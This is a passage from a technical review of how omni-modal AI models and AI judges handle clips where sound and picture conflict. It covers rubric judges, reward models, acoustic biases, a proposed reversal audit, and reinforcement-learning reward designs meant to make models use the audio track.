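Counting errors this way can still favour a caption with an invented sound over one without. If a clip has five events, a caption that includes all five and adds a siren that isn't there has one error, while a caption that includes three and adds nothing has two. A developer who wants fewer invented sounds should weight them more heavily than missed events, or at least record the two counts separately.

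*OmniVChat* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) scores replies so that extra detail can't make up for a wrong central claim. Its test consists mostly of generated videos in which a person talks to the camera and asks something. Each video has a rubric of criteria arranged in tiers. The language model qwen3.7-max reads the reply and the rubric, but not the video, and decides which criteria the reply meets. A reply in the wrong language scores zero. Otherwise, each criterion it meets earns a point only if the reply also meets every criterion in the earlier tiers.

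In one video, the user asks about the pattern on a mug, which is a red silhouette of a reindeer. The first scoring tier is identifying the reindeer, the second is giving the colour and mentioning the silhouette, and the third is a relaxed tone. "It's a red reindeer" earns two of the four points. Mentioning the silhouette as well earns a third point, and only then can a relaxed tone earn the fourth. "It's a red silhouette of a moose" earns nothing because it names the wrong animal, even though the colour and the silhouette are right. For a question about the police car's sound, the first tier could require the reply to say that no siren is audible. A reply that left this out would earn nothing, however vividly it described the street.

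With this kind of judge, the quality of the rubric matters at least as much as the choice of grader. In OmniVChat, one AI agent describes the finished video, another writes the rubric from that description, and people then check the clips. If the first agent sees a police car and reports a siren that isn't in the audio, the rubric will require a siren. The paper also compares six graders, but agreement between them can't reveal this mistake because they all read the same rubric. It is safer to get the reference for the sound from a person or model that can't see the picture.

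### Judges that take in the clip

An omni-modal judge needs no references, so it can score any recording. In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-Omni rates generated videos as people do. They used Sora 2 and Veo 3 to generate one video each from 300 prompts that users had written for video generators. Six doctoral students rated the videos from 1 to 5 on nine measures. Qwen3-Omni rated them on the same measures, with separate instructions for each measure and only the inputs that measure required.

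The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings for three of the measures. The last column gives the best result from an older, specialised tool. That tool is ImageBind for the first two measures, and for the third it is Synchformer, a model that detects whether sound and motion line up.

| Measure | Generator | Qwen3-Omni | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound fits the prompt | Sora 2 | 0.345 | 0.165 |
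| Sound fits the prompt | Veo 3 | 0.259 | 0.294 |
| Sound fits the picture | Sora 2 | 0.121 | 0.209 |
| Sound fits the picture | Veo 3 | 0.160 | 0.316 |
| Sound and picture are in time | Sora 2 | 0.156 | 0.220 |
| Sound and picture are in time | Veo 3 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

Qwen3-Omni was best at comparing the sound with text and worst at comparing the sound with the picture. With 300 videos, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the lowest figures are hard to tell from zero. Most of the videos were good, which leaves little variation to detect and lowers every correlation, but this affected the specialised tools too. Qwen3-Omni also overrated synchronisation, giving Sora 2's videos an average of 4.37, while people gave them 3.41.

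The average scores also suggest that Qwen3-Omni gives too little weight to sound when it judges sound and picture together, a problem Liang and colleagues do not discuss. For Sora 2, people gave 3.82 for how well the sound fits the prompt, 4.73 for how well the picture fits it, and 4.02 for how well sound, picture and prompt fit together. Their joint score is close to their sound score, as one would expect if a poor soundtrack spoils the whole. Qwen3-Omni gave 2.52 for the sound, 4.82 for the picture and 4.73 for all three together, so its joint score is almost the same as its picture score. The pattern for Veo 3 is nearly identical.

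Qwen3-Omni marked the soundtracks down heavily when it had only the sound and the prompt, but barely at all when it also had the picture. Visual dominance would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove it, because the instructions for the three measures differ.

*AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026; not the group that built AVHBench) uses Qwen3-Omni to judge systems that edit videos. An instruction to add thunder should change only the sound, and an instruction to make the clip look like a cartoon should change only the picture. For each of 7,957 instructions, human-checked notes describe what should change and what should stay the same. The judge scores the requested change from 1 to 5, then answers yes-or-no questions about whether the other stream is intact. When an edit concerns one stream, the judge receives only the relevant stream, so that the other can't sway it.

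Under these conditions, the judge's scores fit how the editing systems work. On instructions that should leave the sound alone, MMAudio, which creates a new soundtrack from the picture, scored 39.7 out of 100 for preserving the sound. ZETA, which edits an encoded version of the original sound, scored 93.0. Qwen3-Omni can therefore detect large changes in a soundtrack when the task focuses on the sound.

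Thirteen people also compared edited clips. Qwen3-Omni agreed with individual people on 67.0 percent of pairs, close to the 71.1 percent on which people agreed with each other. The gap is wider on Kendall's τ, which compares whole rankings and is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. τ was 0.353 between Qwen3-Omni and people, and 0.546 between people. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on slightly fewer pairs (66.2 percent), but its rankings were closer to theirs (τ = 0.440). Qwen2.5-Omni agreed with people on 60.4 percent of pairs, but its rankings were almost unrelated to theirs (τ = 0.092).

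These figures combine several measures, including general quality, so they do not show how well a judge performs when the picture suggests a sound that isn't there.

### Reward models trained on preference pairs

Training on preference pairs can make a general model a much better judge, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model to use the sound. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces several reward models and a benchmark, Omni-RewardBench. The benchmark has 3,725 pairs of responses in nine tasks, which include answering questions about videos or audio and generating images. Each pair comes with a written criterion for comparing the responses. No task combines picture and sound, so the benchmark contains no audio-video conflict. A separate benchmark from the ACL 2026 conference has the same name, and scores on the two are not comparable.

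One result suggests that a reward model can improve on audio questions without getting better at recognising sounds. Jin and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on 317,000 pairs involving text, images and video, but no audio, and its accuracy on the audio questions still rose from 60.5 to 70.6 percent. Training on the text pairs alone raised it to 69.8 percent. Text pairs can hardly have taught the model to recognise sounds, so most of the gain probably came from judging written answers better.

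For *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected answers from stronger and weaker models to questions about audio as well as images and videos. Two other models compared the answers on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. Kong and colleagues dropped the pairs on which these two models disagreed, leaving about 41,000. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni on these pairs, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, to write a comparison for each criterion before choosing the better answer.

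The trained judge chose the preferred answer in 80.2 percent of video pairs, up from 66.3 percent before training, and in 66.8 percent of audio pairs, up from 62.4 percent. A version that did not write out the comparisons reached 68.7 percent on video and 64.3 percent on audio. Making a judge address each criterion separately therefore seems to help, especially for video.

Neither result shows that the judge can tell a real siren from an implied one. The answers in the video training pairs came from versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which has no audio input. For the audio test, Kong and colleagues turned written chatbot requests into synthetic speech and kept the original human preferences between the answers. A transcript would contain everything the judge needs, so the 66.8 percent mainly reflects how well the judge understands spoken requests and compares answers to them.

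Kong and colleagues also had the judge choose the best of five answers from Qwen2.5-Omni. Accuracy on AVQA was 1.7 points higher than with a majority vote. AVQA clips have both picture and sound, but GPT-4o solved about three-quarters of the questions from a single silent frame, so the judge may not have needed the sound for this gain either.

### How a judge comes to reward the error

A judge with visual dominance is nearly always right on ordinary clips but usually wrong on clips where sound and picture conflict. Suppose it combines the evidence from both streams to choose between "a siren wails" and "people talk in traffic". On a clip with a real siren, the sound favours the first answer by 4 to 1 and the picture favours it by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 36 to 1 for the right answer. If the track has no siren, the sound favours the second answer by 4 to 1, but the picture still favours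 the first by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 for the wrong answer. If the judge's scores are used as rewards, training will reinforce answers that describe sounds missing from the track.

The models that serve as judges have this weakness when they answer questions themselves. Qwen3-Omni, the judge in both Omni-Judge and AVENUE, correctly classified the sound of only 15 percent of the swapped clips in MMA-Bench, and it never reported the silence in the muted videos from Wen and colleagues. In OmniVChat, its instruction-tuned version scored 0.186 out of 1 on questions about absent objects and false claims, such as a man calling the bright yellow sweater he is holding navy blue. A judge also has to reject a confident false statement when it reads "a siren wails" in an answer about a clip with no siren. Choosing between two answers is easier than describing a sound unaided, so a model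 may make fewer of these errors as a judge, but that needs testing.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 30 percent of conflict clips. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 21.6 percent, and any two judges agree on 58 percent. If they are all wrong on the same clips, they agree every time, and the vote is still wrong on 30 percent. High agreement can therefore mean that the judges share a bias.

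### Acoustic shortcuts in speech judges

Judges of recorded speech are a real example of a shared bias. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges on clips that differed in one controlled respect. They call a cue an "acoustic shortcut" if it is easy to detect and either affects a quality judgement despite being irrelevant or affects the judge much more than it affects people.

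Making a clip 6 decibels louder, with no other change, led all five judges that can compare two clips to favour it. On average, they preferred the louder clip 57.8 percent of the time, counting a tie as half. Three of these judges are built on Qwen2.5-Omni and two are Gemini models, so the bias is not limited to one family. People preferred the louder clip even more often (61.2 percent), so checking the judges against human ratings would not have exposed the problem.

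More detailed wording had a larger effect. In pairs of spoken sentences with the same meaning, the judges preferred the more detailed one 70.7 percent of the time. People preferred it 54.7 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from chance. Length alone does not explain the judges' preference, because they tended to reject a short clip when Huo and colleagues padded it with silence or repeated its words. The judges also slightly preferred happy speech to neutral speech, while people preferred neutral speech.

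These figures do not carry over directly to a judge of written answers, which has a different task. But a judge that prefers detail could easily favour a description with an invented siren, because the siren adds a detail. Loudness and emotion matter more directly when an omni-modal model answers in speech.

The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the cue that had changed the decision, so they were little help in finding these biases. For the same reason, an explanation that mentions "the clearly audible siren" is weak evidence that the judge detected a siren.

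### The reversal audit

A direct way to test whether a judge uses the sound is to keep the picture and the two responses fixed and change only the track:

1. Choose a clip whose picture suggests a particular sound, such as a police car with its siren on, and a second track, such as a dog barking and a woman laughing.
2. Write one response for each track, such as "A siren wails over the traffic" and "A dog barks while a woman laughs".
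3. Ask the judge which response better describes the sound of the original clip.
4. Replace the siren track with the garden track and ask again.
5. Repeat both questions with the responses in the opposite order, in case the judge favours whichever comes first.

When the audio track changes, a judge that uses the sound must switch its choice from the siren to the dog. A judge that relies on the picture or the wording makes the same choice both times, because neither has changed, so it is right exactly once. The reversal rate is the share of clips for which the judge is right with both tracks. This test applies the balancing idea from Ma and Lin's sets of four to the judge.

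The following table uses invented counts to show how two judges might perform on 100 clips, each with its original track and a swapped one.

| Result | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both tracks | 20 | 75 |
| Right only with the original track | 76 | 15 |
| Right only with the swapped track | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong with both tracks | 2 | 4 |
| **Accuracy on original clips** | 96% | 90% |
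| **Accuracy on swapped clips** | 22% | 81% |
| **Reversal rate** | 20% | 75% |

A developer who tested only ordinary clips would choose judge A, the worse judge for this purpose. Even random guessing would give a reversal rate of 25 percent. With 100 clips, judge B's rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, and 400 clips would halve that.

For a reward model that gives each response a number, the size of the change is also informative. With *v* for the picture, *a* for the track, and *y<sub>s</sub>* and *y<sub>d</sub>* for the siren and dog responses, the margin is

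$$m(v,a) = r(v,a,y_s) - r(v,a,y_d).$$

The margin should be positive with the siren track and negative with the garden track. If it only falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the sound has some influence but doesn't change the choice. Repeating this with a garden picture and the same two tracks gives four margins in total, which can be used to calculate the audio effect, the picture effect and the Shortcut Index as for a model's answers.

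A judge could pass this audit without recognising either sound. It might detect that the garden track does not fit the police car, then choose the response that fits the picture less well. Some items should use two tracks that both clash with the picture, such as the garden and a piano, with one response matching each track. Neither response then fits the picture better, so detecting a mismatch does not help the judge choose between them.

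The audit also needs questions about the picture, because a judge that always follows the sound would otherwise get a perfect score. When the judge has to choose the response that better describes what is visible, changing the audio track must not change its choice.

Replacing a siren with the garden track makes an easy test. Street traffic without a siren makes a harder one, and a muted track tests whether the judge can recognise silence. It makes sense to report these groups separately, since a judge may do well on one and fail on another. The two responses should be similar in length and detail, and the tracks equally loud, so that the shortcuts seen in speech judges don't affect the result. People should confirm the right response by listening without the picture.

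The audit also works for text-only judges, but the captioning model has to write new reference captions from each track. The audit then tests the captioning model and the judge together. If the judge doesn't reverse its verdict, comparing the two captions shows whether the captioning model missed the change or the judge ignored it.

### Design choices that make a judge listen

Sound and picture should have separate scores. In Omni-Judge, low scores for the sound barely showed in the joint score, whereas separate scores would show which stream needs more training. If training requires a single number, averaging is risky because a response with 0.2 for sound and 1.0 for picture gets the same 0.6 as a response with 0.6 for both. A tiered rule like OmniVChat's avoids this by giving no credit for other details until the claims about the designated stream are right.

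At least one judge should receive the sound without the picture, so that a visible police car can't bias its verdict on whether there is a siren. A text model can split the response into atomic claims and send each to the right judge. "A police car passes" goes to a judge that receives only the picture, and "a siren wails" goes to one that receives only the sound. Claims about both, such as "the dog on the left is barking", still need a judge that receives both sound and picture, and that judge should have a high reversal rate.

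A sound-only judge can still be wrong. Qwen2-Audio, for example, was wrong about most of the absent sounds in CMM's audio-only samples. A sound-only judge also can't use lip movements to make out a muffled word, so it suits questions about what is audible better than questions about what someone said.

Claims are easier to check when each one has a time stamp. If a response places a siren between 3 and 7 seconds, the sound-only judge can examine just those seconds. Muting them should then lower the score for the siren claim. If the score stays the same, it did not depend on the sound. The time stamps also need checking, because omni-modal models are poor at timing. In Liang and colleagues' tests, giving Qwen3-Omni more frames per second did not reliably bring its ratings of synchronisation closer to people's. A specialised tool such as Synchformer is a better choice for checking the time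 stamps.

The most direct way to stop a trained reward model from ignoring the sound is to include reversals in its training data. Each pair of responses appears twice with the same picture but a different audio track, and the preferred response changes with the track. As with DPO on balanced pairs, a reward model that ignores the sound then can't get its average loss below 0.693, the value before training. The audit must be run on recordings that weren't used in training.

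Finally, the judge should be able to answer "cannot tell". When traffic nearly drowns out a siren, a forced choice encourages the judge to guess from the picture. Allowing a third answer makes the task harder. The best reward model from Jin and colleagues was right on 73.7 percent of pairs when it had to choose a response and 65.4 percent when a tie was also possible. The judge needs separate labels for a tie, which means that the two responses are equally good, and "cannot tell", which means that the evidence is too weak. Pairs that it can't decide can go to a person or be left out of training.

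The audit results should include the share of undecided pairs, because a judge could improve its accuracy by leaving every difficult clip undecided. If it gives a definite answer with both tracks for 80 of 100 clips and reverses correctly on 72, its reversal rate is 90 percent on the clips it decides but 72 percent overall.

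## Rewarding use of the right stream in reinforcement learning

Rewarding correct answers does not train a model to use the sound, because an answer guessed from the picture is usually correct too. Several groups have therefore added rewards for using the right stream. Ma and Lin tested six such designs and measured how they changed the influence of sound and picture. None of the six removed the picture's influence on questions about sound. Other groups report clear gains from related designs, but mostly tested them on ordinary clips.

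### Why listening and guessing earn the same reward

Suppose a police car's siren is wailing, the question is "Do you hear a siren?", and GRPO samples four answers. Two are "Yes" because of the sound, one is "Yes" because of the picture, and one is "No". The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each "Yes" gets a weight of +0.58 and the "No" gets −1.73, so GRPO reinforces the guess from the picture as much as each answer from the sound.

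Over many clips, a model can earn more reward by guessing from the picture than by listening. Suppose the picture gives the right answer on 95 percent of ordinary clips and the sound on 80 percent, because some sounds are faint. Training then favours looking. Conflict clips, on which the picture always gives the wrong answer, can reverse this. If they make up a share *f* of the training clips, looking earns 0.95(1 − *f*) on average and listening still earns 0.80, so listening earns more once *f* passes about 16 percent.

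Even with enough conflict clips, GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If the right answer for a clip follows the sound, and the model gives that answer 5 percent of the time, about 81 percent of the groups of four answers sampled for that clip contain no right answer. All four answers in such a group score 0, so the group has no effect on training. The hinge loss in Ma and Lin's repair avoids this problem because it directly compares the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, however unlikely the right one is.

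Ma and Lin also point to a 2025 study by Rouditchenko and colleagues, in which gains from GRPO on questions about audio persisted after the researchers removed the audio.

### Six attempts to reward listening

In Ma and Lin's trials, the model describes the picture and sound before it answers. The first four of the six designs add a judge's score for this description to the usual rewards for format and accuracy. The score has a weight of 1.0 in the first design and 0.3 in the other three. Each run lasted 1,000 GRPO steps, and Ma and Lin compared each trained model with the model it started from.

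| Design | How it works | Change in Shortcut Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Graded description | An external model grades the description on an open scale | +0.019 (0.005 to 0.033) |
| Description gain | A judge without the clip answers from the description, which earns a reward for improving the judge's answer | −0.002 (−0.018 to 0.015) |
| Description and answer | The same kind of judge answers, and the reward combines its correctness with that of the model's own answer | +0.005 (−0.010 to 0.020) |
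| Yes-or-no verdict | A judge that receives the sound or the frames decides whether the description is accurate and sufficient | Inconclusive |
| No added reward | Only format and accuracy count | +0.003 (−0.011 to 0.016) |
| Swapped clips added | Some training clips come from Ma and Lin's sets of four | −0.021 (−0.036 to −0.007) |

The Shortcut Index, the picture's share of the total effect on the answer, started near one half in every run and stayed there. Adding swapped clips helped a little, but the supervised repair on the same kind of clip lowered the index by 0.36.

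The index can stay the same while both effects grow, so it does not show some of the change. The graded description increased the picture effect and left the audio effect unchanged. The two designs in which the judge has no clip increased both effects, and the picture effect somewhat more. In one, both effects started at about 0.89, and the audio effect rose by 0.051 and the picture effect by 0.069. GRPO with no added reward increased the picture effect about twice as much as the audio effect.

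Hiding the clip from the judge probably did not help because the model can write the description from the picture. If the model sees a cello and writes "a cello is playing", the judge answers "Is there a cello sound?" correctly on an ordinary clip, and the description earns the full reward. The reward checks that the description contains the answer, but not where the model got it.

The yes-or-no verdict is the design most worth repeating, but Ma and Lin evaluated it on only 31 of the 65 development questions about sound. The picture effect fell by 0.178, with an interval from a fall of 0.40 to a rise of 0.04. A judge that receives the sound can in principle reject a description of a cello that isn't playing, provided the judge passes an audit with reversed tracks.

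### How equal weights can favour the picture

The graded design gave the picture and sound descriptions equal weight, but its judge awarded the picture score about three times as often as the sound score. If, for example, 30 percent of responses earned the picture score and 10 percent earned the sound score, at one point each, the average response would gain 0.3 points from the picture and 0.1 from the sound. The picture would then supply three-quarters of the added reward.

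GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses. In 75 percent of groups of four, at least one response would get the picture score and at least one would miss it. The same would be true of the sound score in only 34 percent of groups. In the rest, all four responses would have the same sound score, so the model would learn nothing from it.

The tilt depends on the actual rates as well as their ratio. With rates of 90 percent for picture and 30 percent for sound, the picture score would vary in 34 percent of groups and the sound score in 75 percent, so the sound score would provide a training signal more often. The measured result, a larger picture effect and an unchanged audio effect, fits the first case better. Part of the cause may be that the model often leaves the sound description empty, which gives the judge little to reward. A closely related starting model did this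 in nearly all of its responses on AVHBench.

Raising the weight of the sound score would not help in groups where no response earns it. Training on supervised examples of sound descriptions before reinforcement learning could help the model start earning that score. For a question about sound, it also makes sense to score only the sound description, since rewarding a description of the picture encourages the model to write about the wrong stream.

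### Why the swap reward was always zero

A more direct approach is to reward a response when its answer depends on the right stream. Ma and Lin designed such a reward for GRPO. After the model has written its reasoning, they recompute the answer margin twice, once with the designated stream replaced and once with the other stream replaced. The response earns the reward only if the margin changes sign when the designated stream is replaced and keeps its sign when the other is.

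Before training, they tested this on 179 prompts with four responses each. None of the 716 responses met the condition, and the margins before and after a swap were almost perfectly correlated. Every response would have scored 0, so training with this reward would have been pointless.

The problem is that the written reasoning stays in place when the clip changes. Suppose the model has written "The audio contains a low string melody, which is a cello." The next word is then almost certain to be "yes". Replacing the cello sound with a trumpet might lower the margin only from 6.1 to 5.8, but it would have to fall below zero to earn the reward. This happens even if the model wrote the sentence because of what it heard, since the text then determines the answer.

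The model would have to write a new response for each version of the clip. If its answer changed when the sound changed but not when the picture changed, the responses together would show that it had listened. This takes at least three times as much generation, and the reward applies to the whole set, so it is harder to assign to any one response. It is simpler to treat each version as a separate question with its own correct answer, roughly as Ma and Lin did when they added swapped clips to GRPO.

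### Naming the right stream, then reasoning separately

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Separate First, Fuse Later*, reward a model for naming the stream that contains the decisive evidence. To get the labels, they gave Qwen3-Omni questions from AVQA with the sound alone, the picture alone, and both together, and sampled several answers each time. A question counted as solved if enough of the answers were right and the reasoning behind them was similar.

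A question is labelled "audio" if the model solved it with the sound alone and with both streams, but not with the picture alone. The opposite pattern gives "visual", and a question the model solved only with both streams is labelled "audio-visual". Li and colleagues dropped the other questions, such as those the model solved under every condition, and kept about 14,000. The picture alone was not enough for any "audio" question, so selecting questions this way already makes a reward for correct answers favour listening on those questions.

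During training the model receives both streams. It has to name the decisive one, reason about the picture, reason about the sound, combine the two and answer. The first stage of GRPO rewards only the right label in the right format. The second stage uses

$$R = R_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\mathrm{mps}},$$

where *R*<sub>acc</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and *R*<sub>mps</sub> is 1 for a correct label in the right format.

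When all the answers in a group are equally accurate, the reward for naming the right stream supplies the whole training signal, even with a weight of only 0.2. Suppose all four answers are correct but only two name the right stream. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so after normalization the answers are weighted +1, +1, −1 and −1. However, this reward depends only on which stream the model names, so a model could name the sound and then answer from the picture.

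An attention mask is meant to prevent this by stopping the model from attending to the picture, or to its own reasoning about the picture, while it reasons about the sound. This blocks the route suspected in the MMA-Bench study, where step-by-step reasoning made a retrained model much worse at identifying sounds. The separation is incomplete because the mask does not cover the positions that hold the sound, which can still collect information from picture vectors earlier in the sequence and pass it on.

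The table gives accuracy on AVHBench.

| Model and training | About sound (%) | About picture (%) | Do they match? (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, untrained | 74.3 | 82.0 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni, accuracy reward only | 75.2 | 81.7 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, full method | 80.8 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untrained | 61.4 | 70.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, full method | 62.3 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 64.8 |

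Qwen3-Omni scored 78.3 percent overall when trained with only the label-and-format reward, higher than with only the accuracy reward. But the accuracy-only version seems to have lacked both the separate reasoning and the mask, so the 5.5-point gap between it and the full method does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Much of the improvement needed no training. Asking the untrained Qwen3-Omni to reason about each stream separately raised its accuracy on matching from 66.4 to 74.9 percent. When Li and colleagues filled in the label "audio" for it, its accuracy on questions about sound rose from 74.3 to 79.4 percent, about four-fifths of the full method's gain, so the model could already use the sound better than it did by default. If a product's questions clearly name a stream, labeling that stream in the prompt is an obvious first thing to try.

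Qwen2.5-Omni, the model Ma and Lin used in their trials, gained 0.9 points on questions about sound, which is within the margin of error. Nearly all the benefit was on questions about the picture.

This is the only reasoning method here whose test includes conflict clips. Almost half the clips in that test, AVHBench, have swapped sound, but Li and colleagues report one score for swapped and ordinary clips together. They also do not separate scores for real and absent sounds, so the 6.5-point gain on Qwen3-Omni could come from inventing fewer sounds, missing fewer, or both.

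### Comparing the full clip with each stream alone

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVideo-R1*, also start from Qwen3-Omni, but their reward compares the model's answers with and without each stream. Training has two stages. In the first, with 88,173 examples, the model picks out the moments that matter for a question and writes a caption for each. In the second, with 12,887 examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as depending strongly on both sound and picture, the reward is

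$$R = r_{\mathrm{format}} + r_{\mathrm{ans}} + r_{\mathrm{attn}}.$$

The last term is a bonus of 0.3, which the model gets if its answer from the full clip scores at least as well as both its answer from the silent video and its answer from the sound alone.

The bonus is a weak test of listening because the model only has to score at least as well with the full clip as with the silent video. If it answers "Yes" to the siren question from the picture, it scores 1 in both cases and gets the bonus. A correct answer to the full clip always gets the bonus, because no answer can score higher.

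The bonus has no effect when answers score either 0 or 1 and the whole group shares the same two single-stream scores. If the model can solve the question from one stream, a correct answer earns 1.3 and a wrong one 0. If it can't, a correct answer earns 1.3 and a wrong one 0.3. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so both cases produce the same weights as rewards of 1 and 0. OmniVideo-R1 uses a closely related algorithm with the same normalisation. Its answer scores are continuous, so the bonus has some influence, but probably not much.

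On three sets of questions about ordinary videos, removing the bonus lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (OmniVideoBench), 0.7 points (Daily-Omni) and 0.3 points (WorldSense), all within the margins of error. The full method improved these scores by 7.8, 19.2 and 11.8 points over the untrained model, so nearly all of the gain came from other parts of the method.

Most of it came from the first stage, where the reward has a different problem because its judge, Qwen3-VL, has no audio input. The judge's instructions are to accept a described sound if it is "contextually plausible given the visual scene" and to penalise only sounds that blatantly contradict the picture. A caption that invents a siren for a silent police car would pass. The second judge, which decides whether the chosen moments support the answer, may likewise treat a visible speaker as evidence for what someone said.

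Chen and colleagues checked whether the trained model uses sound by removing it. Accuracy fell from 82.8 to 68.7 percent on Daily-Omni and from 65.8 to 50.3 percent on WorldSense, so the model clearly gets useful information from sound. But none of their tests, including this one, made the sound and picture conflict. A model could pass them all by using sound to fill in what the picture leaves open, while still relying on the picture whenever the two disagree.

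### Separate credit for sound and picture clues

*OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses harder questions to make ordinary accuracy a better test of listening. One question is how many years separate a mother's birth from the year engraved in a ring. The model has to work out her year of birth from an age that someone mentions and a date on a visible calendar, then compare it with the engraving.

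A generated question was kept only if a model answered it correctly with both streams and incorrectly with the sound alone, the picture alone or the text alone. The evidence was also stored as short written clues, some from the sound and some from the picture. This produced 112,463 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 18,991 for reinforcement learning.

The clues help decide which words in a response deserve credit. The model first writes a response without them. The same model then computes the probability of each word four times: with no clues, with the sound clues, with the picture clues, and with both. The clip and the response stay the same. If Δ is the rise in a word's log-probability compared with no clues, the interaction is

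$$S = \Delta_{AV} - \Delta_A - \Delta_V.$$

Suppose the sound clues alone raise the log-probability of the mother's year of birth by 0.5, the picture clues alone by 0.2, and both together by 2.0. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so most of the increase comes from combining the two kinds of clue. If the sound clues alone raised a word's log-probability by 1.0, the picture clues alone by nothing, and both together by 1.0, the interaction would be zero.

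The method combines this interaction with the joint gain Δ<sub>AV</sub> and uses the result to adjust the weight that GRPO gives each word. The formula keeps the new weight between 0.9 and 1.1 times the original, so its sign never changes. If wrong reasoning leads to the right answer, its words therefore still become more likely, only slightly less so than the others.

Lin and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives, each trained from the same starting model for the same 150 steps. RLSD is an earlier method that uses only the joint gain. The table gives accuracy on their own benchmark and on OmniVideoBench.

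| Training | OmniReasoningBench (%) | OmniVideoBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-Omni) | 33.2 | 37.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.0 |
| Then GRPO | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| Then RLSD | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| Then separate clues | 42.5 | 50.0 |

The new method also beat the other two on the other three benchmarks in the comparison, so its advantage is probably real. The advantage is surprisingly large for an adjustment of at most 10 percent per word, and I want to see it repeated with other random seeds. On questions about events in the video, the full training process raised accuracy by 16.1 points when the model chose from a list, but by only 4.2 points when it had to produce the answer itself. The correctness check during reinforcement learning used multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of that gap.

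OmniReasoningBench depends on sound far more than most benchmarks do. Without audio, the strong model Qwen3.5-Plus scored 17.2 percent on the multiple-choice questions about events in the video and 8.7 percent on the open-ended ones. The same model scored 68.8 percent without audio on Daily-Omni, where OmniVideo-R1 made its largest gain.

But the spoken age and the calendar contribute different facts, so the model should use both, whereas it must ignore the picture when asked about the sound of a swapped clip. The interaction term adds no extra reward for ignoring the picture, because a correct answer needs only the sound clues. Lin and colleagues did not include conflict clips in their main tests.

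### Captions that link sounds to events

Caption rewards have the advantage of applying to everything the model writes. Ma and Lin's repair left most sound descriptions empty. Two projects trained Qwen2.5-Omni to write captions that connect sounds with visible events, such as "a hammer falls with a loud crack".

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AVSCap*, first fine-tuned the model on captions for about 40,000 videos, then used GRPO on 2,000 more. The reward adds three scores. One is 1 if the caption's length is between 200 and 2,048, and 0 otherwise. Another measures how much of the reference speech the caption reproduces in the right order. The third concerns the paired events in a reference caption, each consisting of something visible and the sound that goes with it:

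$$R_{\mathrm{syn}} = \frac{\text{paired events that the caption covers}}{\text{paired events in the reference}}$$

GPT-5 compares the two texts and marks which events the caption covers. On a benchmark of 1,226 videos, the trained model covered 57.7 percent of the paired events, compared with 7.0 percent for the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni and 48.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Its coverage of sound effects rose from 7.2 to 30.8 percent. These gains include the effect of the supervised stage, which trained the model to write in the style of the references.

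The weakness of coverage as a reward is that it ignores invented events. Suppose the reference for a video of a silent police car contains "people talk as the car passes" and "traffic hums while pedestrians wait". A caption that covers both but adds "its siren wails" scores 1, while one that covers only the first and invents nothing scores 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the caption with the siren. The benchmark measures coverage too, so it would not reveal the error.

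*AVoCaDO* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar checklist. GPT-4o splits a reference caption into key points, including links between sound and picture, and GPT-4.1 checks how many of them the new caption mentions. This check also doesn't penalize a caption for mentioning a siren that isn't in the clip.

The reward for dialogue is stricter. It matches the caption's spoken lines with the reference, checks who said them, and calculates both recall (the share of reference lines that the caption gets right) and precision (the share of the caption's lines that are right). The reward is their F1 score:

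$$R_D = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference has four lines and the caption gets three exactly right. If it includes no other lines, precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and the reward is 0.86. If it also invents two lines, precision drops to 0.6 and the reward to 0.67. Applying the same formula to noises and music would penalise the siren. A text model could list the sounds in the caption and compare them with a description written from the audio track alone.

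AVoCaDO also tested whether captions should treat the streams together. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about videos from captions alone, and did 15.8 percent better on average with captions written from both streams than with separate captions of sound and picture joined end to end. But captions written directly from both streams sometimes left things out, so for the training data Chen and colleagues had Gemini describe each stream separately and then combine the descriptions. This is close to the approach in *Separate First, Fuse Later*, even though the test result seems to go against it.

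That second step also gave Gemini the original video, so it had another chance to add a sound that the picture suggests. For AVSCap, Wang and colleagues numbered every sound in the audio description and discarded a combined caption if any number was missing or repeated. They also checked that the meaning of each sound had not changed. These checks protect the real sounds well, but an invented sound with no number could still get through.

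The main evaluations of both captioning models use videos with their original sound. They show that the models mention more sounds and place them more accurately in time, but they do not test what the models write when sound and picture disagree, as when a dog barks over a picture of a police car.

### Do the results contradict each other?

The failed trials and the reported gains are compatible because the projects measured different things. Ma and Lin measured the Shortcut Index on immediate answers, with no reasoning. The other projects trained models to write reasoning or captions and tested that output. Reinforcement learning could improve that output without changing the immediate answers.

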